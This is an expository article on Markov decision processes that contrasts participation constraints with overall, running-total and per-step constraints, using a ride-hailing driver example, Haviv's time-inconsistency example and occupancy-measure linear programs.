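# Participation constraints and cumulative constraints in sequential planning

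## The two kinds of constraint and a small example

Sequential planning means choosing a series of actions when each action affects both the immediate reward and the choices available later, usually with some chance involved. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now also used in economics, telecommunications and machine learning. In a basic MDP, a single planner maximizes expected total reward. Many practical problems add a constraint. For example, the planner may have to keep expected energy use within a budget, or may depend on a driver or subscriber who can leave.

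Both conditions bound an expected sum, but they apply at different times. The energy budget applies once, to the total expected at the start, while the condition on the subscriber's patience applies again every month, to the sum expected from then on.

### States, histories and policies

An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. When the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and the process moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For now, the process never visits a state twice and eventually reaches a terminal state in which nobody earns anything. Any process with a fixed number of steps can be put in this form by making a separate copy of each state for each step.

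The problems treated here have a second party, the participant, who receives a reward $g(s,a)$ whenever the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The participant chooses no actions and can only stay or leave. (Most of the literature says "principal" for the planner and "agent" for the participant.)

A history $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)$ lists the states and actions so far, ending in the current state. A policy $\pi$ sets the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action after every history, and the planner commits to it in advance. A memoryless policy uses only the current state $s_t$, and a deterministic policy never randomises. In an ordinary MDP, some policy that is both memoryless and deterministic is optimal, and the planner can find it by working backwards from the last state. With participation constraints, the best policy may need to use the history or randomise, so this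 method may not find it.

The onward value is the expected sum of rewards from now to the end, given the history. For the participant it is 0 in the terminal state, and otherwise

$$V_g^\pi(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[\, g(s_t,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_t,a)\, V_g^\pi(h,a,s') \Big].$$

The planner's onward value $V_r^\pi(h)$ has the same formula with $r$ in place of $g$. Neither party's onward value includes rewards already collected.

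### The two constraints in symbols

In both versions the planner looks for the policy with the largest $V_r^\pi(s_0)$, the planner's own expected total from the initial state. The overall constraint is

$$V_g^\pi(s_0) \ge 0,$$

a single inequality. The participation constraint is

$$V_g^\pi(h) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every history } h,$$

which is one inequality per history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the process. The history consisting of $s_0$ alone is among them, so every policy that meets the participation constraint also meets the overall one. The planner's best value under the participation constraint is therefore never higher, and is often lower.

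The 0 stands for the value of leaving, after any costs of leaving. The same constraint also covers cases where this value is nonzero or varies between states. If leaving from state $s$ is worth $o(s)$ to the participant, with $o = 0$ at the terminal state, we can replace each reward $g(s,a)$ by $g(s,a) - o(s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, o(s')$. When these rewards are summed from the current state to the end, the intermediate terms cancel in expectation, so the onward value falls by exactly $o(s)$. The requirement that the original onward value be at least $o(s)$ is therefore equivalent to requiring that the new one be at least 0.

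A participation constraint allows a step that leaves the participant worse off only if later rewards are large enough to offset the loss. For example, a step worth −3 to the participant is acceptable if what follows is worth 4 in expectation, because the onward value before the step is then 1. If the participant instead collects the 4 first and then faces the −3 step with nothing after it, the onward value at that point is −3, so the participant leaves and keeps the 4.

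An overall constraint permits both orders, and it also permits averaging across trajectories. Gan and Mandal (2026) point out both problems in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Low costs early on can offset high costs later, and good trajectories can offset bad ones, which doesn't help someone on a bad trajectory. They instead require the expected discounted cost still to come (discounting means that later costs count for less) to satisfy $V_c^\pi(h) \le \theta(s_t)$ after every history that can actually occur, where the threshold $\theta$ may vary with the current state. With $c = -g$ and $\theta = 0$, this is the participation constraint in discounted form. The constraint makes sense even when nobody is threatening to leave. In one of their examples, a robot reaches a narrow passage near people, and the collision risk from that point on has to be acceptable, however safe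 the trip looked when it began.

### Where the two constraints come from

The overall constraint is studied in the theory of constrained MDPs, for which the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. The planner maximises one expected total while keeping another, such as cost or delay, within a limit. Memoryless policies suffice, and the planner can find the best one by linear programming over the expected number of times each action occurs in each state.

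The participation constraint comes from economics, where it is also called individual rationality. It requires that nobody end up worse off by taking part than by staying out. In a one-shot setting this is checked once, but over time it must be checked repeatedly, and economists were studying the repeated version decades ago. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) considers a firm and a worker who can each leave a long-term contract at no cost and trade at a random market wage instead. In the best contract that neither side ever has an incentive to break, each market wage has a fixed interval, and the contract wage moves each period by the smallest amount that brings it into the current interval. Today's wage therefore depends on yesterday's, and through it on the earlier history. Similar history dependence arises in MDPs.

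In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) constructed a payment scheme for people who receive private information over time, and showed that it satisfies everyone's participation constraints "after all histories". They explain in a later survey, *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017), that the scheme works by giving each person a continuation payoff equal to what that person's presence adds to social welfare from then on. Besides meeting participation constraints, the designer in that literature has to get people to report their private information honestly.

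In *Planning with Participation Constraints*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022) removed the private information, kept the participant's right to leave, and studied the resulting problem in a general MDP. Their planner always sees the true state and knows the participant's rewards, which makes the problem easier to solve. Their second paper, *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022), gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for it. If the planner must also ensure honest reporting, even a close approximation is hard to compute.

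The motivating case is a ride-hailing company that assigns rides to drivers. The company wants someone to take the ride to an isolated area or the pick-up outside a bar at closing time, but drivers would rather not and can log off. An obvious remedy is to promise a driver who takes a bad ride priority for a good one afterwards. The planning problem is to decide how much to promise and to whom.

### Why the planner can assume that nobody leaves

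The participation constraint excludes every policy under which the participant would leave at some point. That seems too strict, since a planner might do better by letting the participant go when keeping them costs more than it brings in.

We can get round this by giving the planner an "end" action in every state, which pays both parties 0 and takes the process straight to the terminal state. We can then change any policy so that the planner chooses "end" after each history where the participant would leave, and keep the rest of the policy the same. From that point both parties get 0, as they would have if the participant had left, so the new policy gives each party the same expected total as the old one. It also meets the participation constraint, because the onward value is now 0 where the participant would have left and was already at least 0 wherever the participant chose to stay. The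 best policy that meets the constraint is therefore at least as good for the planner as any policy that relies on the participant leaving.

Zhang and colleagues call this a revelation principle, the economists' term for results that let a designer build people's foreseeable responses into the plan. It depends on the planner being able to foresee those responses. A company that misjudges what drivers dislike will not know where to put the "end" action, and some drivers will leave when it had not planned for them to.

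The constraint covers every history, including histories that the policy never produces. Including these does not make the planner worse off, because the policy can prescribe "end" there.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) uses a similar device. There, the agent picks the actions and the principal offers payments for them. Adding a "terminate" action with no reward and no cost guarantees the agent at least 0, so the individual rationality constraint always holds and can be dropped. In planning with participation constraints, the planner picks the actions, so the constraint has to stay, but the argument shows that imposing it does no harm.

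### The driver example

A company assigns two rides to a driver. The first is a hard ride H or an easy ride E, each with probability 1/2. The hard ride gives the company 1 and the driver −1/2, while the easy ride gives the company 0 and the driver 1/2. Both lead to the same place, J, where the company makes its only choice. It can assign a profitable ride, which gives the company 1 and the driver 0, or a pleasant ride, which gives the company 0 and the driver 1. Then the process ends. The four states are the start, H, E and J. The driver sees which ride has come up before taking it and can leave at any point, in which case both sides get 0 from then on. A driver who is indifferent stays.

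Suppose first that the company imposes only the overall constraint. It chooses the profitable ride at J every time and expects

$$\tfrac12(1+1) + \tfrac12(0+1) = 1.5,$$

which no plan can beat, since the company earns the most it can at every step. The driver's expected total is $\tfrac12(-\tfrac12) + \tfrac12(\tfrac12) = 0$, so the constraint holds, just. On paper the plan is fine.

Now suppose the driver can leave. A driver who draws the hard ride faces an onward value of $-\tfrac12 + 0 = -\tfrac12$ and signs off, so the company gets nothing. A driver who draws the easy ride stays to the end, and the company gets 1. The plan is therefore worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5$, a third of its value when the driver cannot leave. The overall constraint held only because the easy ride offset the hard one in the average, but a driver who has drawn the hard ride decides whether to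 stay based on the onward value of that ride alone.

To keep the driver, the company has to repay the hard ride at J. Let $q$ be the probability of the pleasant ride after H. The driver's onward value at H is $-\tfrac12 + q$, so $q$ must be at least 1/2, and the company has no reason to go higher. After E the driver needs no repayment, and the company can always choose the profitable ride. The plan is worth

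$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12(0+1) = 1.25.$$

Using the "end" action anywhere would only forfeit rides that earn the company something, so the most it can earn with a driver who can leave is 1.25.

This plan uses both memory and randomisation. At J, the company has to remember whether the driver came from H or E, even though the state and the rides on offer are the same either way. If the driver came from H, the company also has to flip a coin. Memory and randomisation are each worth 0.25 in this example.

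Without memory, the company must use the same $q$ at J whichever ride came before. The hard ride still requires $q \ge \tfrac12$, so the company's value, $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + (1-q)$, is at most 1.0. The company loses value because it also compensates drivers who had the easy ride.

If the plan can use memory but can't randomise, the company can offer drivers coming from H either the profitable ride, which makes them leave, or the pleasant ride, which gives them more than they need to stay. Offering the pleasant ride is better for the company, and the plan is then worth $\tfrac12(1+0) + \tfrac12(0+1) = 1.0$.

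With neither, the company can give everyone the pleasant ride at J and earn $\tfrac12(1+0) + \tfrac12(0+0) = 0.5$. It can also earn 0.5 by choosing "end" at H and the profitable ride at J, which is the paper plan with the driver's departure made explicit.

| Plan | Last ride after H | Last ride after E | Planner's value | Driver's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the overall constraint, on paper | profitable | profitable | 1.5 | 0 |
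| The same plan when the driver can leave | none, the driver has left | profitable | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Best plan that keeps the driver | coin flip | profitable | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Best such plan without memory | coin flip | coin flip | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best such plan with memory, no randomising | pleasant | profitable | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best such plan with neither (pleasant-ride version) | pleasant | pleasant | 0.5 | 1.0 |

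In every row where the driver stays to the end, the two values add up to 1.5, because either first ride is worth 1/2 to the two sides together and either last ride is worth 1. This gives another way to see why the company can get at most 1.25. The driver must get at least 0 after drawing H, and gets at least 1/2 after drawing E because the easy ride alone pays that much. The driver therefore averages at least 1/4, and the company can have the rest. The fixed total is a convenience of this example. In general, the planner's choices also change how much there is to divide.

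The timing of the coin flip also matters. Zhang and colleagues' basic model lets the participant leave before the planner's random choice of action. They note that adding a state that means "about to take this action" can also let the participant leave afterwards. The 1.25 plan still works with that change. A driver at J who learns that the coin has come up "profitable" has already finished the hard ride, so the driver's onward value is 0 and the driver stays. The plan would fail if the company flipped the coin at H and announced the result before the hard ride, because half of the drivers there would learn that no repayment was coming and would leave.

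## Choosing the constraint that fits the problem

A planner who wants to keep costs within a limit may mean any of four things. Let $c_t$ be the cost of step $t$, with a negative cost standing for a gain, so that $c_t = -g(s_t,a_t)$ when the participant bears it. The four constraints are:

- an overall constraint, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big] \le B$, which applies once, at the start
- an onward constraint, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t' \ge t} c_{t'} \mid h\big] \le \theta(s_t)$, which applies after every history $h$ that can occur
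- a running-total constraint, $c_0 + \dots + c_t \le B$, which must hold at every $t$ with certainty
- a single-step limit, $c_t \le \xi_t$, which must also hold at every $t$ with certainty.

The participation constraint is the onward constraint with $\theta = 0$.

### Where each one fits

The overall constraint suits a quantity totalled over many runs, such as a delivery firm's fuel bill for a year of trips. One expensive trip is acceptable if cheap ones make up for it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity partly to convenience, since the constraint has the same form as the objective and a planner can combine the two into a single weighted reward.

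An onward constraint suits problems in which someone reassesses the future at each point. The ride-hailing driver does this. So do customers of an automated investment platform, another example in *Planning with Participation Constraints*, because they see every trade and can withdraw their money at any time. Gan and Mandal add the example of online services, whose operators monitor reliability continuously and may freeze new releases once failures have used up an agreed allowance. A service shouldn't enter a congested state if too many failures are expected from there on, even if the forecast at launch was within the limit.

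A limited fuel tank requires a constraint on the running total of fuel used. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the fuel burned on each road as a cost, the tank's capacity as the budget and a stop at a filling station as a negative cost. As they put it, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". A plan is useless if the car can run out of fuel before a planned refuelling stop, even if it uses only half a tank on average.

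A speed limit applies to each step separately, regardless of what happens at earlier or later steps. Wachi and colleagues let the threshold vary with time, to cover limits that change along the road. Control engineers often state such a limit as a safe set of states that the system must never leave. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) use this definition in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. Meeting the limit still requires planning ahead, because a car can be inside the safe set but already too close to a wall to stop. The planner therefore has to keep the car in the smaller set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely.

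The next table applies all four constraints to some very small plans, with every limit set to 1.

| Plan | Overall | Onward | Running total | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 3, then gain 4 | allowed | allowed | broken | broken |
| Gain 4, then cost 3 | allowed | broken | allowed | broken |
| Coin flip, then gain 4 or cost 3 | allowed | broken | broken | broken |
| Cost 1 in each of five steps | broken | broken | broken | allowed |

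The first two rows show the earlier loss of 3 and gain of 4 in both orders. A running total gives the opposite result to the onward constraint, because it allows a loss that earlier gains have already offset. Modelling a driver's patience as a running total therefore gets the order of the rides backwards. The plan may assign the pleasant rides first and the hard ones afterwards, when the driver has no reason to stay.

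### Which constraint implies which

The onward constraint implies the overall one when $\theta(s_0) \le B$. The running-total constraint implies the overall one with the same $B$, because a total that never ends above $B$ can't average more than $B$.

If no cost is negative, any part of the sum is at most the whole, so keeping the running total within $B$ also keeps the expected onward cost within $B$ after every history, and keeps the cost of each step within $B$. The converse does not hold. For example, if a process has a cost of 1 per step and stops with probability 1/2 after each one, its expected onward cost never exceeds 2, but its total cost can be as large as the horizon allows. Single-step limits imply the other three constraints only when they are small enough for their sum to stay within the budget. With at most $T$ steps and a limit $\xi \ge 0$ on each, every total is at most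 $T\xi$.

If costs can't be negative and every limit is 0, all four constraints are equivalent because each forbids any cost. McMahan and Zhu make this point about dangerous states, which a planner can model with a cost of 1 for each visit and a budget of 0. The choice of constraint matters once the planner will tolerate some cost, or once gains can offset it.

Wachi and colleagues prove a closer connection for costs between 0 and 1. A planner can turn a limit on the whole sum, required with certainty, into single-step limits by setting each step's limit to the budget that remains,

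$$\eta_t = B - \sum_{t'<t} c_{t'}$$

Without discounting, a process that never spends more than its remaining budget never overspends in total, because costs are nonnegative. The remaining budget depends on the history, so the limit isn't fixed in advance and the planner has to keep track of past spending. The paper proves a similar result for the overall constraint, using the expected remaining budget, but there the limits depend on the policy that the planner is trying to choose. None of the paper's seven formulations is an onward constraint.

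A small experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how limiting damage with certainty differs from limiting expected damage. Going left earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the process. If damage must stay within 5 units with certainty, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. If expected damage is limited to $c$, the paper's policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ every time. With $c = 5$, that probability is 5/6, so one run in six does no damage and about 13% of runs do more than 10 units.

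Both policies earn 5 on average, and going left exactly five times also meets the expected limit, so the overall constraint doesn't force the damage to vary. But it gives the planner no reason to prefer this steady policy, and a method that searches only memoryless policies won't find it, because following it requires keeping count of the left moves.

### Haviv's example

In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from every state the plan can reach. This is Bellman's principle, and it is why working backwards from the end works. In 1996 Haviv published a small example in which the principle fails under an overall constraint. Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse the example in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

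The process runs forever, so rewards and visits to bad states are measured as long-run averages per step. The expected frequency of visits to bad states must not exceed 0.125. From the initial state $x$, the process moves to chain 1 or to state $y$, each with probability 1/2. Chain 1 is a group of states that the process never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. At $y$, the planner makes the only decision. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which pays \$10 per step and has a bad-state frequency of at most 0.05. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which pays \$20 per step and has a bad-state frequency of 0.1.

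A planner who starts at $y$ should choose $b$, because it pays twice as much and 0.1 is within the limit. A planner who starts at $x$ can't. With $b$, the expected frequency is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15,$$

which is above 0.125, so the planner must choose $a$. The state, the actions and everything that can happen from $y$ onwards are the same in both cases. The only difference is that a process starting at $x$ might have gone into chain 1, and by the time it is at $y$ the planner knows that it didn't.

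This is called time inconsistency. A plan that was optimal at the start stops being optimal, or even feasible, when the planner poses the same problem again later. Chong and colleagues quote a definition by Shapiro that rules this out by requiring that optimal decisions not depend on scenarios the planner already knows cannot happen.

Their own first answer is that Bellman's principle survives if the constraint changes along the way. Suppose the limit is $L$, the plan reaches $y$ with probability $p$, and the bad-state frequency averages $\bar f$ when it goes elsewhere. The frequency $f_y$ from $y$ onwards must satisfy $p f_y + (1-p)\bar f \le L$, or

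$$f_y \le \frac{L - (1-p)\bar f}{p}.$$

The right-hand side is the residual limit. In Haviv's example it is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$, because chain 1 uses up 0.1 of the allowance and the remaining 0.025 covers a branch that occurs half the time. Action $a$ is the right choice at $y$ under a limit of 0.05. More generally, Chong and colleagues prove that, under their optimality conditions, an optimal policy for the original constraint is also optimal at each state it reaches for the residual constraint there.

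Whether 0.05 is a sensible limit depends on what the 0.125 limit was for. Suppose ten thousand machines start at $x$ and a regulator audits the total time they spend in bad states. Half of them end up in chain 1 and exceed the limit, so the others have to average 0.05, and $a$ is correct. If instead the limit protects the people who work beside each machine, the people at $y$ gain nothing from a stricter rule that makes up for accidents elsewhere.

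### Squander or save

A residual limit can also become far too loose. In a second example from Chong and colleagues, a person enters a lottery and wins with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner chooses whether to squander the money, and a loser chooses whether to buy a yacht. The expected frequency of being broke must not exceed 0.3. For a loser, this frequency is 0.4 with the yacht and 0.2 without it.

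A loser therefore has to do without the yacht, which leaves a slack of 0.1 on the branch that almost always happens. All of it passes to the winner. The residual limit after a win is

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1/100$ the residual limit is 10.2, and no frequency can exceed 1, so the constraint doesn't restrict the winner. Chong and colleagues state that squandering is optimal whenever $\varepsilon < 1/11$, but $\varepsilon \le 1/8$ is enough, because the residual limit is then at least 1. The winner has this freedom because winning is so unlikely that ruin after a win hardly affects the average, not because the winner is rich.

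The driver example has a milder form of the same flaw, because all the slack from the easy ride goes to the hard ride, where the driver logs off.

### Constraints on each path

Haviv's remedy was to remove the expectation and require the long-run frequency of bad states to stay within the limit on every sample path (every course the process can actually take) with probability 1. A policy that meets this condition at $x$ also meets it at every state it can reach, so a low frequency on one path can no longer offset a high frequency on another. In the lottery example, squandering breaks the limit no matter how rare a win is. The remedy still lets winners and losers behave differently. In a variant where either may buy a yacht, the winner can buy one without exceeding the limit and does so, but the loser can't.

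The objection to this remedy is that it leaves Haviv's own example without a solution. Half of all paths enter chain 1, where the frequency is 0.2 whatever the planner does, so no policy can keep the frequency within 0.125 on every path. Haviv noticed this problem but did not resolve it.

Chong and colleagues reply that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions. The planner's choice at $y$ doesn't affect whether the process enters chain 1, so they drop the limit on that chain and apply it to chains 2 and 3 separately. Action $b$ is then right whether the planner starts at $y$ or arrives there from $x$.

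The reply works for a limit that protects people at each place. It does not help a regulator who audits the total, because it raises the true average from $x$ to 0.15. It also needs care when the planner has some influence over whether the process enters chain 1. Chong and colleagues maintain that a limit set at $x$ would still misrepresent the effect of the choice at $y$. That is fair, but the decision that sends the process into chain 1 would then need its own constraint.

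An onward constraint with the same limit in every state fails on Haviv's example for the same reason as the sample-path constraint. Limits that vary by state avoid the problem, since limits of 0.2 in chain 1, 0.15 at $x$ and 0.125 at $y$ permit $b$. The problem doesn't arise in planning with participation constraints, because the planner can always choose "end" and give the participant exactly 0.

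### Carrying the limit along

A later proposal keeps the limit in expectation, or in some other measure of risk, and explicitly updates it as the process unfolds. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, begin with a problem caused by measuring risk only once. In one of their examples, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. Adding a further cost of 10 in either case gives a total of 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the variance must stay below 25, the best remaining plan adds 20 when the first step costs 0 and 10 when it costs 10. The planner deliberately incurs an unnecessary cost of 10 in the first case so that the total is always 20.

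Their alternative builds the risk of a whole sequence from one-step measures, working back from the end, and adds the current threshold $r$ to the state. When the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, it also assigns a threshold $r'(s')$ to each possible next state, subject to

$$c(s,a) + \rho\big(r'(s')\big) \le r,$$

where $\rho$ is the one-step risk measure. In the simplest case $\rho$ is the expectation. The policy is then optimal at every later point for the threshold assigned to that point, which gives time consistency in the same sense as the residual limit does.

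Recording the residual limit doesn't make it reasonable, though, and the lottery shows this. Chow and Pavone set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and give the following values:

| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

They mistakenly report that the best plan within a limit of 0.3 is to save in both cases, for an expected enjoyment of $0.1 \times 30 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$. Squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives an enjoyment of 14, and its probability of ruin is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is within the limit. The recursion allows this plan by assigning a threshold of 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser.

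Those figures are for plans that don't randomise, the only kind Chow and Pavone consider. With randomising, it is better to use the slack to let the loser squander some of the time. Squandering gains the loser 10 and adds 0.2 to the chance of ruin, a much better rate than the winner's 20 for an added 0.95. The best plan is then for the winner to save and the loser to squander with probability of about 0.64, which raises expected enjoyment to 17.75. This plan is no more consistent over time, since a loser who is about to squander faces a 0.4 chance of ruin.

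Capping the threshold that each state can receive, $r'(s') \le \theta(s')$, removes the loophole. Squandering after a win would need a threshold of 1, so a cap of 0.3 rules it out, and saving in both cases is the only deterministic plan left. If $\rho$ is the expectation, the recursion with such a cap is exactly the onward constraint.

A cap keeps the plan feasible at every later point, but the planner may still want to change it. Once the driver has finished the hard ride, the company would earn more by skipping the coin flip at J and assigning the profitable ride. This is also a form of time inconsistency, which is why the model has the planner commit in advance.

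### Modelling the option to leave

A planner who has chosen a participation constraint still has to decide what leaving is worth, who can leave and when.

A planner can lower the value of leaving by charging a fee for it. Zhang and colleagues describe a cable company that offers a discount for the first 6 or 12 months and charges an early termination fee to anyone who switches during that time. They point out that a low fee makes new users harder to keep but more willing to sign up. In the driver example, suppose the driver receives a penalty $F$, such as a worse rating, for signing off after the first ride has come up. At H the company now needs only $-\tfrac12 + q \ge -F$, where $q$ is again the probability of the pleasant ride after H. With $F = 1/4$, $q$ falls to 1/4 and the company's value rises from 1.25 to 1.375. With $F = 1/2$, $q$ is 0 and the company's value reaches the full 1.5.

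A penalty of 1/2 turns the participation constraint back into the overall one. The driver agrees at the start, when the expected total is 0, and can't profitably leave afterwards. In general, a large enough exit fee leaves only the constraint at signing. The deterrent effect that Zhang and colleagues mention is small in such a model, because nobody who stays pays the fee. Fees mostly deter people who expect to want to leave for reasons the planner hasn't modelled.

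The next choice is between an "ex-ante" constraint, where the participant decides before the planner randomly draws an action, and an "ex-post" constraint, where the participant decides after the draw. The 1.25 plan works either way, but in other problems the difference can be large. Suppose the last ride is either worth −1 to the driver and 1 to the company, or worth 1 to the driver and 0 to the company. If the driver must accept before the draw, choosing the ride with a fair coin gives the driver 0 and the company 1/2 on average. If the driver can refuse after the draw, the driver refuses the bad ride and the company gets 0. For a ride-hailing company, the choice depends on what its app shows drivers. *Planning with Participation Constraints* notes that drivers can sometimes see the destination in advance, and that when they can't, they may guess it from the pick-up point. If drivers guess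 well, the ex-post constraint is the safer assumption.

Some planners want to keep people from joining. Zhang and colleagues give the example of authorities trying to deter young people from a gang that nobody can leave. The authorities can't observe who has joined, so they have to commit to costly enforcement and carry it out even if it has deterred everyone. They aim to keep the expected onward value of membership at or below 0 at all times, and reversing the sign of the rewards turns this into the ordinary participation constraint. The constraint applies after every history, so a crackdown that ends early fails because people can wait until it is over and then join. The model also covers after-school programmes, because the constraint depends on the difference between the rewards of staying out and those of joining. Whether the planner wants people in or out, the model assumes that their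 decision is final. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of someone who quits and may come back later.

Thresholds can also differ between states, as in Gan and Mandal's constraint. When each state has a single threshold, a planner can absorb it into the costs, as it can with a varying outside option. Zhang and colleagues let the onward value lie in any of several separate intervals, which may also differ by state. A company could use this to model a rule that it must either release a worker with exactly 0 or guarantee a value of at least 2. Shifting the rewards cannot reproduce the gap between 0 and 2, but Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can handle it.

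A planner who knows the participant's rewards only roughly can raise the required onward value above 0. *Planning with Participation Constraints* suggests a margin that matches the confidence interval of the estimate. In the driver example, suppose the driver's loss from the hard ride is between 0.4 and 0.6. Setting $q = 0.6$ keeps every driver in that range and gives the company 1.2 instead of 1.25. If the company keeps $q$ at 0.5 and the true loss is 0.55, the driver signs off at H and the company gets 0.5.

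## Planning under one overall constraint and checking the result

The overall constraint is the easiest of the four to plan with, because the planner only has to solve one linear program. The solution is useful even if the participant can leave, since one backward pass through the states shows where they would leave.

Write the constraint as $V_g^\pi(s_0) \ge b$, where $b$ is the smallest expected total that the participant may receive.

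### State-action frequencies and the linear program

For a given policy, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers are the state-action frequencies (most of the literature calls them the occupancy measure). If the process never visits a state twice, $x(s,a)$ is the probability that the planner reaches $s$ and takes $a$ there.

The planner earns $r(s,a)$ each time, and the participant $g(s,a)$, so the expected totals are

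$$V_r^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a), \qquad V_g^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} g(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $x$, and both formulas hold for every policy, including one that uses the history. The planner can therefore choose the frequencies first and work out the policy afterwards:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_a x(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[s=s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \\
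& \sum_{s,a} g(s,a)\,x(s,a) \ge b, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line contains the flow equations, one for each state except the terminal one. They require the planner to act in a state as often as the process arrives there, with $\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]$ counting the arrival at the start. The third line is the constraint, and each further constraint adds another row. The program has one variable for each pair of state and action, however many histories there are, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time.

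The policy follows by division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is 0, the process never reaches $s$, so the planner may choose any action there, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They write the program in discounted form, which multiplies each $p$ by the discount factor $\gamma$, so that a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit.

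In the driver example, the company has a choice only at J. The flow equations fix the frequency of the start at 1 and those of H and E at 1/2 each. If $y$ is the frequency of the profitable ride at J and $z$ that of the pleasant one, the program reduces to

$$\text{maximise } \tfrac12 + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad y + z = 1, \quad -\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + z \ge b.$$

For $b$ between 0 and 1, the solution is $z = b$ and the company's value is $1.5 - b$. The "end" action can't improve on this, because the sum of the two sides' totals never exceeds 1.5.

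With $b = 0$, this is the earlier plan worth 1.5 on paper, under which the driver leaves at H. The company could try to fix this by requiring a higher average for the driver. The best plan that keeps the driver gives the driver 1/4, so suppose the company sets $b = 1/4$. The solution is then to assign the pleasant ride at J with probability 1/4, whichever ride came first. The company's value on paper is 1.25, the same as it earns under the best plan that keeps the driver.

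### Why a memoryless policy suffices

The values are equal because the two plans have the same frequencies and therefore the same expected totals. The best plan that keeps the driver flips its coin only after H, and half of all drivers come from H, so it also assigns the pleasant ride with an overall probability of 1/4.

Any policy has a memoryless replacement of this kind. Take a policy $\pi$ with frequencies $x$, and let $\pi'$ be the memoryless policy that the division formula gives. To show that $\pi'$ has the same frequencies, go through the states in the order in which the process can visit them:

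1. Both policies begin in $s_0$, so they visit it equally often.
2. Suppose they have the same frequencies in every state that can come before $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the expected number of arrivals at $s$ is $\sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$ under either policy.
3. At $s$, the policy $\pi'$ divides these visits among the actions in the proportions that $\pi$ produces on average, so the frequencies at $s$ are also equal.

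Two policies with equal frequencies have equal expected totals for every reward function, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. The planner and the participant therefore each expect the same total from $\pi'$ as from $\pi$, so a planner with only overall constraints can ignore the history without doing worse.

There is no such order when a process can return to a state. For discounted rewards, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) instead treats the flow equations as a linear system. Once $\pi'$ is fixed, discounting guarantees that the system has only one solution. The visits under $\pi$ and under $\pi'$ both satisfy it, so they are equal. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) extend the equivalence to continuous states and actions in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*.

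The memoryless replacement preserves only totals counted from the start. *The Fundamental Theorem*, in RL Theory's lecture notes, warns that the replacement depends on where the process starts and may not match the original policy's value at every state. For the driver at H, the coin-flip plan has an onward value of 0 and its replacement has −1/4, but the frequencies don't show this difference.

### How much randomising the plan needs

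An ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but adding constraints can make some randomising necessary. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that, with $K$ constraints, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic one. A planner with one constraint therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

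For a finite MDP, this follows from a general property of linear programs. If a program of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has at most as many positive variables as the program has rows. With $n$ states that the process can reach, the program has $n$ flow equations and $K$ constraint rows, so at most $n + K$ frequencies are positive. Each of the $n$ states needs at least one positive frequency, which leaves at most $K$ extra positive frequencies.

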